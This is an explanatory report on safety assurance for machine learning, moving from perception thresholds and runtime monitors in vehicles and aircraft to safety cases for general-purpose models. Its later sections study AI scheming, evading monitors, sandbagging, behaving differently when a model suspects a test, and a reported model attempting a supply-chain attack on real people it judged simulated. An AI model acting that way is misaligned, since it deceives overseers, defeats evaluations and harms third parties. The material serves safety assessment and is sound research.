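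Different thresholds make sense if the rest of the system behaves differently in each condition. In fog, the first detector misses the sign in 60% of frames, so with ten frames it misses the sign in all ten about once in 165 approaches. If the car drives at half speed, it gets 20 frames over the same distance, and the detector misses the sign in all 20 about once in 27,000 approaches. A low detection rate per frame could then be acceptable in fog, if the errors are independent and the fog does not hide the sign until the car is almost there.

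Salay and colleagues show how to derive such thresholds. For each dangerous scenario, they multiply three quantities: how often the scenario occurs, how likely the dangerous run of errors is within it, and how likely those errors are to cause a crash. They then split the likelihood of the errors by condition, using sources such as weather records for how common each condition is. Developers can then divide the acceptable crash rate between scenarios and conditions.

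A developer working to such a budget will be tempted to allow more errors in rare conditions, because those errors add little to the total. This may be reasonable for fog if everyone on the route meets it about equally often. It is much harder to defend when the rare cases are a group of patients. Women made up a small share of the data in the kidney example, but a missed diagnosis harms a woman with kidney failure as much as it harms a man. A minimum standard for each group of people is easier to justify than a budget that only limits the total.

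Separate thresholds also require more tests, and someone has to choose and justify each threshold. The people who set them must know which conditions matter, and ordinary test scores may not show this. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues examined a network that detected pedestrians. They covered the lower half of each detected person in 383 street images from Munich and checked how parts of the network responded. One part was active for 85% of visible lower bodies but only 5% of covered ones.

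That part of the network evidently depended on people's legs, which a parked car or a pushchair can hide. A count of missed pedestrians would not have shown this dependence. A team that set thresholds only for weather and light could meet all of them and still have a detector that performs badly beside a row of parked cars. Burton and colleagues conclude that developers need several kinds of evidence, including analysis of what the network has learned. Because their experiment measured activity inside the network, it identified a condition worth testing but did not show how many pedestrians the detector would miss.

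### Leaving the hard conditions out

Developers can also narrow the operating domain. If the car stops using the first detector in fog, the detection rate on the remaining frames is 97.9%. The car then needs a reliable way to recognise fog, and passengers need another way to travel in foggy weather.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tried a version of this with real driving images. They used a ready-made YOLO detector and sorted the images into ten groups by weather, scene, time of day and image quality. The detector was unreliable in two groups, so they excluded those from the operating domain. The reduced domain still covered 87% of the images held out for validation.

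Even in the remaining domain, the rate of missed objects was about 23% per frame, weighted by how common each group was and with a margin for sampling error. One group excluded from the domain was overcast city streets by day at particular values of brightness, contrast and clearness, but other overcast city streets stayed in. No driver could see that boundary, so the car would need a monitor to detect when it had left the domain. Salvi and colleagues assumed that such a monitor existed and did not build one.

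They then used Salay and colleagues' template to build a safety case for one scenario, a stopped car ahead. They assumed a stopped car every 500 metres and, to be cautious, treated every missed frame as a crash. On those assumptions, the car would crash about every 2.2 kilometres. But in their example, the car loses track of an object only after nine misses in a row and crashes after another five. The chance of 14 misses in a row would be about 1 in 770 million if errors were independent, and 23% if they always occurred together. Narrowing the domain had not shown which figure was closer to the truth.

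A second monitor could watch for likely errors inside the domain. Salvi and colleagues compared five kinds of monitor, including one that guessed at random. A neural network prevented the most errors that could cause a crash with the stopped car, but it also raised a false alarm in 77% of frames, so a car that reacted to every alarm could hardly drive itself. Their own monitor raised false alarms in only 3% of frames, but prevented none of the dangerous errors. The validation images contained only about a dozen such errors, so the ranking of the monitors could easily change with more data.

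The figures are also inconsistent. The detector is the same for every monitor, so the errors prevented and the errors remaining should add up to the same total for each. For missed objects of any kind, the totals range from 40% to 47% of frames. Small differences between the monitors therefore mean little, but the contrast between 77% and 3% false alarms is too large for this inconsistency to explain.

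In a clinic, excluding difficult inputs leaves more work for people. The tumour tool could meet a 95% threshold if the clinic used it only with the new scanner, where it finds 96% of tumours. But if three-quarters of patients go through the old scanner, radiologists would have to read those patients' images without the tool.

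## Confidence that is updated in operation

Most assurance cases support a single decision before release, when developers know least about fog, old scanners and other difficult conditions. A dynamic assurance case instead ties each claim to stated conditions, and engineers revise it as they collect data from use. The case for the campus shuttle might start with a well-supported claim about dry daylight and a claim about rain that still lacks enough evidence. The shuttle would stay in its depot on wet days until the developer could support the claim about rain.

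Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases in 2015. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) distinguished two kinds of revision. Engineers should revise the written argument at fixed points between missions, because it exists to convince people. During a mission, the system needs an updated number that its software can act on. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a software tool, tried on a nuclear inspection robot scenario, that regenerates the written argument whenever formal specifications or verification results change.

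### A guarantee for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, present a method for revising claims about a learned component from field data. The data can come from shadow mode, in which the model runs in a real vehicle but controls nothing. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the operating domain into situations. The team chooses features such as weather and time of day, and each combination of their values is one situation. Three features with two values each give eight situations.
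2. Attach a guarantee to each situation. This is an opinion in subjective logic on whether the component will behave safely there, for instance by detecting a pedestrian.
3. Update the guarantees from field data. If the vehicle is 80% sure that it was raining when the model missed a pedestrian, the miss adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.
4. Weight each guarantee by how often its situation occurs, which gives an overall figure for the component.

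Herd and colleagues first tried this on simulated data with eight situations and known failure rates. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had come close to the true rates, and the rarest situations had the most uncertainty. They then applied the method to a YOLO detector and a large public set of driving images. The results for pedestrians include these:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
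|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The weighted estimate equaled the pooled estimate of 65.3% because the weights came from the same images. Its uncertainty was 21 times as large as the pooled estimate's, mainly because the method includes uncertainty about rare situations and about how often each situation occurs.

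Herd and colleagues classify fog at dawn or dusk as a situation where recall looks adequate but uncertainty is high. However, recall there was 25%, which is not adequate, and even 22 pedestrians are enough to suggest a real weakness. If the pedestrians were independent cases, a 95% interval for recall would run from about 10% to 44%. Several may have appeared in the same image, though, which would widen the interval.

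The method also depends on knowing which situation the vehicle is in, because a small labelling error can make a dangerous situation look both safer and better understood. If 1% of the clear daytime cases are mislabelled as fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated recall in fog rises from 25% to about 51%, and its uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030. Herd and colleagues report that uncertainty rises with such mistakes, but under their formula, any added evidence lowers it.

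### Reacting within seconds

An estimate based on thousands of cases changes slowly, but an operator needs to know at once if a detector starts missing traffic cones at roadworks. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) attaches a safety performance indicator to a claim. The indicator is a measurement with a limit, and crossing the limit counts as evidence against the claim.

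One example is a cone detector in a driving simulator. In tests before release, it found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, a recall of 95.7%. During operation, a monitor checks ten frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten frames without a violation raise confidence in the claim slightly, while any violation immediately turns some of the belief in it into disbelief.

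If three of the ten frames are violations, the monitor's disbelief is 3/12, or 0.25. A strictly proportional penalty would cut a belief of 0.95 in the claim to about 0.71. Ordinary counting would barely lower the belief, since three failures are few beside 2,440 earlier results. In one simulated scene, the detector missed several cones, probably because they were partly hidden. Belief fell at that point and then recovered slowly.

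Herd, Heinemann and colleagues deliberately prioritized quick reaction over exact Bayesian updating. The result is useful as an alarm, but its value of 0.71 is no longer the probability that the claim is true. An operator therefore cannot compare it with a confidence threshold derived from gains and losses, and has to find a suitable alarm level by trial and error.

The indicator in the example also has two weaknesses. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never violate the limit, so confidence in its 95.7% recall would keep rising. A stricter limit would help, but would cause more alarms when only two or three cones are in view. Frames without cones also count as successes, so an hour on a motorway without cones would increase confidence in cone detection. Counting only frames with cones would fix this.

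The simulator also gave the monitor the cones' true positions. A monitor on a real road needs another source of correct answers, such as a second sensor or later review by people. Clinics can sometimes provide such a source more easily, as in the phased introduction of the prostate cancer tool, where pathologists first diagnosed each case without it.

### Stop, slow down or continue

Asaadi and colleagues built a measure of confidence that doesn't require the correct answer. They tested it on a simulated unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway, where a neural network used camera images to estimate the nose wheel's distance from the centreline. The claim was that this distance stayed below 2 metres. A second model calculated the probability that the claim was true from the network's estimates, the image, the aircraft's likely earlier positions and a check for unusual images. It could also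 forecast this probability about two seconds ahead.

The claim counted as false once the probability of being more than 2 metres off the centreline reached 30%. Software used this probability and the aircraft's state to select a command to continue, slow down or stop. The 30% threshold came from engineering judgement about how to avoid leaving the runway without stopping too often. Under the earlier formula for gains and losses, this threshold treats continued taxiing off the line as about 2.3 times as bad as a needless stop. That ratio would be dangerously low if a 2-metre error meant a crash, but at 2 metres the aircraft still had some pavement left.

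In one test under an overcast midday sky, a network trained only in clear weather detected 1% of the occasions when the aircraft was too far from the centreline. The second model detected 99% of them, but raised a false alarm on 20% of the occasions when the aircraft was close enough. Part of its advantage may have come from its data, which covered a wider range of weather than the network's training data.

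### Counting warnings before release

A developer may also want to use such warnings as evidence in the original assurance case. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how to combine them with test results. One source of warnings is an uncertainty wrapper, software around the model that estimates for each input how likely the output is to be wrong. If the estimate is too high, the wrapper warns the rest of the system.

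In their example, a detector may miss a stop sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases, with 99.99% confidence. They write the probability of such a failure as at most

t × (1 − o − d) + o × (1 − g)

Here t is the upper limit on the miss rate from tests, and o is the share of inputs from outside the intended scope, such as foreign roads. The share of misses that the warnings catch is d, and g is the share of out-of-scope inputs that the car recognises. To be cautious, they assume that the detector misses every sign outside its scope. The highest value of t that meets the target changes as they add each consideration:

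| Consideration added | Highest acceptable t |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of inputs are out of scope | 0.15% |
| Warnings catch at least 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| Satellite positioning reveals about half of the out-of-scope inputs | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

The 30% figure is cautious, because the warnings caught 85 of about 200 misses in the example, or 43%. Those 200 misses came from 100,000 images, which gives an upper limit on the miss rate of about 0.26% at the required confidence. The detector would therefore narrowly fail even the loosest requirement in the table.

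Wrong labels cancel the whole benefit from the warnings and the satellite positioning. Checking labels is therefore worthwhile, although Kläs and colleagues assume the worst by treating each wrong label as a possible hidden miss. Their formula is also limited because it rewards caught errors but doesn't penalize false alarms. A wrapper that warned about every image would catch every miss, but the car could never rely on its detector.

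### What to do when confidence is too low

The response depends on how quickly harm could follow and how long the doubt lasts. Kläs and colleagues mention reducing speed, switching to a simpler algorithm with proven safety, asking the driver to take over, and moving the vehicle into a minimal-risk state. The shuttle could slow down when a few frames are uncertain. If confidence in its operation in rain stayed low for a week, the operator should remove rain from the operating domain. If confidence fell in every condition, the operator should withdraw the shuttle.

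Stopping is not always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, gives the examples of a robot that is supporting a person or balancing. Such a robot may need to put its load down or reach a stable position first. Handing control to a person is also risky, because that person needs time, training and a clear account of the problem. For each condition a system monitors, the survey recommends defining the limit, the response, the deadline for that response and who is responsible for resolving the problem.

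Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest acting only after a drop in confidence has lasted for a set time or number of observations, so that a system does not switch back and forth. This delay is reasonable when deciding whether to retrain or withdraw a system, but a car about to miss a stop sign must respond immediately.

Someone must also choose whose threshold applies. Suppose confidence in the shuttle's safety fell from 99.95% to 95%. The developer in the earlier example, whose threshold is 90%, would keep it running, but the resident, whose threshold is 99.9%, would want it to stop.

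### What a monitor costs

Every additional warning can make a system less available. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for this trade-off. Safety gain is the benefit from the monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the service lost when the monitor intervenes.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied these measures to a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images. One checked whether the aircraft's position was within the operating domain, one looked for unusual brightness, colour or detail in the image, and one looked for unusual activity inside the model. Their results correspond to these numbers per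 1,000 images:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Good images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Aircraft position | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Model activity | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors halve the number of errors that reach the rest of the aircraft, but they reject 408 images to do it. Rejecting 408 images at random would have caught about 82 errors, only 15 fewer than the monitors caught. The images that the monitors accept are therefore only slightly more reliable than before.

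The value of this depends on what happens after a rejection. If the aircraft can safely use another source of position, the fall from 202 errors to 105 is valuable. If it waits for and uses the next accepted image instead, the error rate per image used falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

The choice also depends on how bad an error is compared with a needless rejection. Using all three monitors instead of only the one for model activity catches 57 more errors and rejects 245 more good images, or about 4.3 for each extra error caught. An operator choosing between the two should use all three if accepting an error is more than about 4.3 times as bad as rejecting a good image. That choice is easy when a rejection only delays the position estimate by a fraction of a second, but much harder when it makes the pilot abandon the landing.

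### When the monitor fails with the model

A monitor is least useful if it fails on the same inputs as the model. Dario and colleagues tested this by adding fog, blur, noise and other changes to the images. On the original images, the monitor of model activity caught 20% of the model's errors. Under the heaviest noise, the model failed on 82% of images, and the monitor caught only 6% of those errors. Multiplying the model's new error rate by the monitor's original miss rate would have given uncaught errors on about 65% of images, but the actual figure was 77%.

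The usual response is to add a monitor that works differently. The image-property monitor caught every error under the heaviest noise, but only because it rejected every image, including the 18% that the model got right. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for rare, abnormal images, which is reasonable if the aircraft has a fallback that does not need the camera. In common conditions such as light fog, the same monitor could make the system useless for much of the year.

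### Rare situations and new versions

Field data arrive most slowly for the conditions in which developers most need them. The CUBICS test images included only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The method estimated a recall of 33% instead of zero, with an uncertainty of 0.67. That estimate depends more on the starting assumption of 50% than on the single observation, so it should not be used to decide whether trucks are safe in fog. Herd and colleagues say engineers can use the high uncertainty to choose where to test next. Until they have run those tests, the operator can treat the situation as outside the operating domain.

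Adding features multiplies the number of situations, which makes the shortage worse. Herd and colleagues suggest letting related situations share evidence, which would help if heavy rain at dusk resembles heavy rain at night. They also acknowledge that the overall figure covers only situations that someone has defined.

Model updates cause a different problem because CUBICS gives old and new results equal weight, so evidence about a previous version can hide a fault in the next one. Suppose an update cuts recall in clear daytime weather from 65% to 40%. After 1,000 new pedestrians, the combined estimate would still be about 60%. Starting a new count for each version avoids this but discards evidence that may still be relevant.

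Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a way to give earlier evidence partial credit when the conditions change but the vehicle does not. In their example, a vehicle has driven without failure in winter and will now drive in summer. Assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The researchers calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios can then replace about 120 summer ones.

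Their confidence figures look too high. They report a worst-case confidence of about 90% after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios, but some beliefs that satisfy all their conditions give only 85%. Even on their own figures, old evidence is worth much less than new evidence. They leave software updates to future work. Updates are harder to justify in this way because a retrained model can improve on average but get worse in one situation.

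### Who is exposed while the evidence arrives

Learning from failures on public roads means some failures happen near people who never agreed to take part. Shadow mode avoids this because the model's mistakes don't affect the vehicle. But it cannot show how other road users would have reacted to the model's driving.

Once a monitor can intervene, its record becomes harder to interpret. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, which requires detailed records from before it. They give an invented log of 50,000 decisions with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four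 failures", the number of missed dangers could be anywhere from zero to four. They found that even apparently cautious use of such coarse data can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

The main argument for accepting some exposure is that no judgement before release can remove all doubt. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly such judgements can fail. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes introducing a new system in stages, with safe operation at each stage supporting a larger next stage. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes starting small and expanding gradually as common practice for self-driving vehicles.

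Updating confidence in operation can limit the harm if the initial confidence was misplaced. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that its vehicles will cause one serious accident per 100 million kilometres. If it is wrong, they will cause one per million. Over 100 million kilometres, the 5% chance of being wrong adds five accidents to the expected total. If the developer starts with a few vehicles and withdraws them after the first accident, a dangerous fleet causes about one accident instead of 100, so this chance adds only about 0.05 accidents. Three million kilometres without an accident would raise the developer's confidence from 95% to about 99.7%.

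The people near the first vehicles still bear a higher risk per kilometre than those who meet the fleet later. The first stage also has no accident-free driving record to justify it, so the developer needs other evidence, such as simulation, shadow mode and trials with a safety driver. Each major update needs such evidence too. Otherwise, the developer would be exposing people to a largely untested model based on its predecessor's record.

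## Assurance cases for general-purpose models

Engineers know a shuttle will meet rain, so they can track how it performs in those conditions. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot or coding agent, has no fixed task. The same model may draft a hospital letter and change a bank's payment software. Nobody can state its operating domain, because nobody can list all the situations it will meet or estimate how often each will occur.

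### Assuring the product instead of the model

A company can still write an ordinary assurance case for a product that uses such a model. The BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded), from the University of York group behind AMLAS, takes this approach and treats a trained model, whether narrow or general, as one part of a larger system. It is balanced because it covers privacy, fairness and other ethical questions alongside safety. It is integrated because it connects technical evidence to the people and organisations around the system, and grounded because it follows established practice, such as tying claims to a context and matching effort to risk.

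Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What’s Your Context*, build on the BIG argument for general-purpose AI in safety-critical settings. Their examples include conversational assistants for clinics and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions in real time. They warn that the development of these models can be too complex for assurance methods designed around a specific context.

Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to draft discharge letters. Some parts of a case are much easier to write for this tool than for the model:

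| Part of the case | Letter-drafting tool | The model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Context | One hospital, one kind of letter, a doctor who checks each draft | Almost any task, user and connected software |
| Hazards | A short list, such as leaving out an allergy | No complete list |
| Requirement | At most 1 draft in 1,000 omits a recorded allergy | No single measure covers every task |
| Training data | The hospital cannot inspect it | The developer can inspect it, but has no fixed task to compare it with |
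| Test data | The hospital's own letters, kept from the developer | Tests of selected abilities |

The scoping, requirements and verification stages of AMLAS still apply to the letter tool. The data and learning stages largely fail, because the hospital did not train the model and cannot show how it was trained.

The developer could fill that gap with a safety case for the model, which customers could include in their own safety cases. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a hypothetical example in which a company wants an AI agent to write code for its robots, which work beside people. The researchers concluded that customers would benefit from such component cases, but that developers do not currently provide them.

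The hospital therefore has to rely on its own tests and on the doctor who checks each draft. That may be enough for a one-page letter, but the same approach is a much weaker safeguard for the robot company, whose agent may write code faster than anyone can read it.

### What the York group criticises

An assurance case for a tool that writes discharge letters will not address harms the model could cause outside that product, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Since 2024, AI companies and government researchers have therefore worked on safety cases for the models themselves, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues argue that this work uses the term "safety case" but adopts too little of the method behind it.

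Their main objection is that the argument starts too late. Many of these cases concern a finished model and conclude that it is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers do test engines against bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design. A comparable case for an AI model would cover choices such as which material on weapons to remove from the training data.

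This is a fair criticism of cases that rest on tests alone. But a model's developer often learns what the model can do only by testing it, whereas an aircraft engineer knows which part of the design keeps the wing attached. Feakins and colleagues themselves say that developers cannot completely remove dangerous knowledge through the choice of training data, because there is too much of it. Evidence from development can support a case for a general-purpose model, but the case will still have to rely more on test results than one in aviation does.

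They also find gaps in the arguments. In one published example, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. A sideclaim should give the reason why failing a particular set of hacking exercises means that the model could not carry out a new kind of attack.

Another problem is deciding which harms to include. One influential proposal counts only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask when a model trained towards the wrong goal would become a hazard under this definition. The same fault can lead to flattery, bad medical advice or a disaster, so a team that waits until it can foresee a catastrophe may ignore the earlier signs.

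At the other extreme, if human extinction counts as an infinite harm, even a negligible chance of it seems to make the risk infinite. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the ALARP rule eases this difficulty, but it helps only after someone has put a finite value on the harm or set a probability low enough to accept. If the harm is infinite, no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to reducing the risk, and the developer could never stop adding safeguards.

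Feakins and colleagues sketch their own case, which is clearly better structured. Its top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it covers two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the argument covers controls during development, at release and afterwards. But two hazards cannot support a claim about all catastrophes without a sideclaim that the list is complete. The evidence also comes from published research on various models, so the sketch does not assure any particular one.

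Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects more basically that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply assumes that a company writes the case while it can still change the model. It doesn't answer Greenblatt's objection if the company writes the case in the last week before a release.

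### The inability argument, premise by premise

The simplest safety argument for a model is an inability argument, which holds that the model cannot do the harmful thing, so the risk is acceptable whatever its goals are. This argument is attractive because the developer does not have to show that the model has good intentions, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

Google DeepMind published an example in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument with Assurance 2.0. The top claim is that the model, in a given deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Four premises support it:

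- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans.
- It would also need basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about its own deployment and being able to use them.
- The model lacks that degree of stealth, because it did worse than people on tasks designed to stand in for real scheming.
- The model lacks basic situational awareness, because it failed another set of such tasks.

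If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one is safe. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute the premises.

DeepMind bases the requirement for exceptional stealth on a comparison with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The diagram of the argument cites "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

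The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, so Knight Capital does not meet their definition. The CrowdStrike example does, and it shows that one bad change can pass through normal controls and cause severe harm. Nobody in that case was hiding anything, whereas a saboteur would have to make the change look like an honest mistake. That takes some stealth, but probably much less than the premise requires.

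Models also differ from employees in ways DeepMind itself listed as possible defeaters. They can work faster than people, produce more code than reviewers can read, and outperform every human at some narrow tasks. Companies may also decide closely overseeing models is too expensive.

DeepMind cited expert consensus to support its claim about situational awareness. The reviewers found that the cited work supports a weaker claim, that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but doesn't establish how much. One of the cited papers also describes failures that need no awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its developers reward it. The top claim, as worded, covers these failures even though they are not scheming.

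The software around a language model can also supply what the model lacks. The model's instructions may tell it where it is running, and a memory store may let it accumulate knowledge over many sessions. A series of harmless-looking steps may escape notice even if no single step is stealthy. The reviewers described a realistic deployment with 11 components, including people, tools, memory and monitors. DeepMind's tests mainly examined one of these components, the language model.

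### What the proxy tests showed

The premises about what Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do depend on proxy tests, which are simple tasks that stand in for dangerous behaviour. The reviewers compared how likely each result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false, as in Good's measure. They gave their answers in words because the tests overlapped and any numbers would have been highly subjective.

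The best evidence on stealth came from two tasks. In one, the model had to find an opportunity for sabotage, carry it out and remove the traces. In the other, it had to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. Poor results on both are to be expected from a model without much stealth. A long task involving strategic rule-breaking was weaker evidence, because a model could also fail it through poor planning.

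The situational awareness tests had more tasks, 11 in all, but nine of them followed the same pattern, in which the model had to realise that it could finish its work only by changing a configuration file. If the model's result on one of these largely determined its results on the other eight, 11 failures amounted to little more than three separate pieces of evidence. A model could also fail because it gave up early or used its tools badly.

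For both abilities, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show the behaviour in these tests. The safety argument depends on a stronger claim, that the model lacked the ability in a real deployment, and they found only weak support for that.

Like the shuttle's June test, a failed test of situational awareness adds little evidence if models with and without that awareness are nearly as likely to fail. Suppose a model that lacks situational awareness would fail the tests 95% of the time, and one that shows it only with memory and other tools would fail them 80% of the time. An assessor who was 50% confident that the model lacks awareness should then be only about 54% confident after it fails.

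Two inability claims should make the argument stronger than one would, since it needs only one of them to be true. If assessors have 20% doubt about each and the doubts are independent, the chance that both claims are false is 4%. But a model might deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and a model that could do this convincingly would probably have both the awareness and the stealth that the tests were meant to rule out. If half of each 20% doubt comes from this shared possibility, the chance that both claims are false rises to about 11%. DeepMind acknowledged sandbagging as a limitation, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out.

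Some of the missing information was about scope. The case applies to "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind's own teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for immediate successors released within four months. But developers are working to improve models' planning, knowledge of context and understanding of people, which make models both more useful and more capable of scheming. An inability argument therefore needs to state which test result would invalidate it. The developer must then be able to withdraw the model in time, and in the earlier example of a dangerous AI function, confidence in a timely withdrawal was only about 22%.

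The reviewers were deliberately adversarial and judged the case as the basis for a decision to deploy. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or had published it as research, in which case their standard would be severe. They also praised DeepMind for its clear argument and for publishing its tests. The review took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. That labor costs little compared with a leading model, but three months is a long time for a company that releases a new model every few months.

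### When the model suspects a test

Test results are weaker evidence if a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

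The possible effect on the evidence is large. As with the road-sign detector, 59 independent tests without a failure would normally be enough to claim a failure rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Now suppose that a bad model recognises 96% of the tests, behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves in 5% of the rest. Its chance of misbehaving in any given test is

0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002

so it passes all 59 tests about 89% of the time. An assessor who began with 50% confidence that the model was safe, and expected a safe model to pass every test, would end with only 53%. Without test recognition, the same results would have raised confidence to 95%. To make up for the recognised tests, testers would need about 1,500 clean results instead of 59.

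This is a worst case, because a model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring the effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from its behavioural audits, and a judge model scored them. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32% to 36% of those for three earlier Claude models.

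If the model hid bad behaviour in 43% of tests instead of 96%, testers would need about 104 clean results. If its suspicion never changed the outcome, 59 would still be enough. The required number depends almost entirely on how awareness affects behaviour, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's report offers little or no estimate of that effect's direction or size. Developers could estimate it roughly by running the same scenario with and without the clues that reveal a test. The comparison would need to cover the most dangerous situations, which are often the hardest to make realistic.

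A model may also behave worse because it concludes that its situation isn't real. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, an earlier model called Mythos 5 attempted a software supply-chain attack on real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

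Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. The July incident supports this advice, because the model's reasoning also described the situation as simulated when the people were real. When a model's reasoning mentions a possible test, evaluators therefore have good reason to discount a pass but not a failure.

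Test awareness also directly weakens the inability argument. A model that so often considers whether it is being evaluated has at least some awareness of its situation, so its developer would struggle to argue that it lacks basic situational awareness. The inability argument would then depend on the premise about stealth. If that premise fails too, the developer has to argue that safeguards will contain the model. AISI reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, which makes the safeguards argument harder as well.

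### The laboratories' own standards

Even with perfect tests, someone would have to decide what result was acceptable. For general-purpose models, mostly the developers decide. Google DeepMind's framework defines Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's defines AI Safety Levels, and both call for stronger precautions as models become more dangerous. Feakins and colleagues compare these levels with the safety integrity levels used in engineering. Unlike an integrity level, which limits how often a safety function may fail, a capability level describes what a model can do and does not by itself limit how often the precautions may fail.

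DeepMind's safety argument did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition before they could assess the case. In another paper, DeepMind's researchers wrote that society should decide which harms are severe. That is reasonable in principle, but society has not done so. The reviewers also considered the pass rate for the situational awareness tests arbitrary.

The same gap affects decisions about residual risk. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on what the model does. If that rate held in use, a million tasks would include 10,000 with some scheming, which might be tolerable for restaurant bookings but not for changes to a power grid. They want regulators, users and developers to decide how much risk to tolerate, but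 they also describe acceptance as the job of the "risk owner", who at present is usually the developer.

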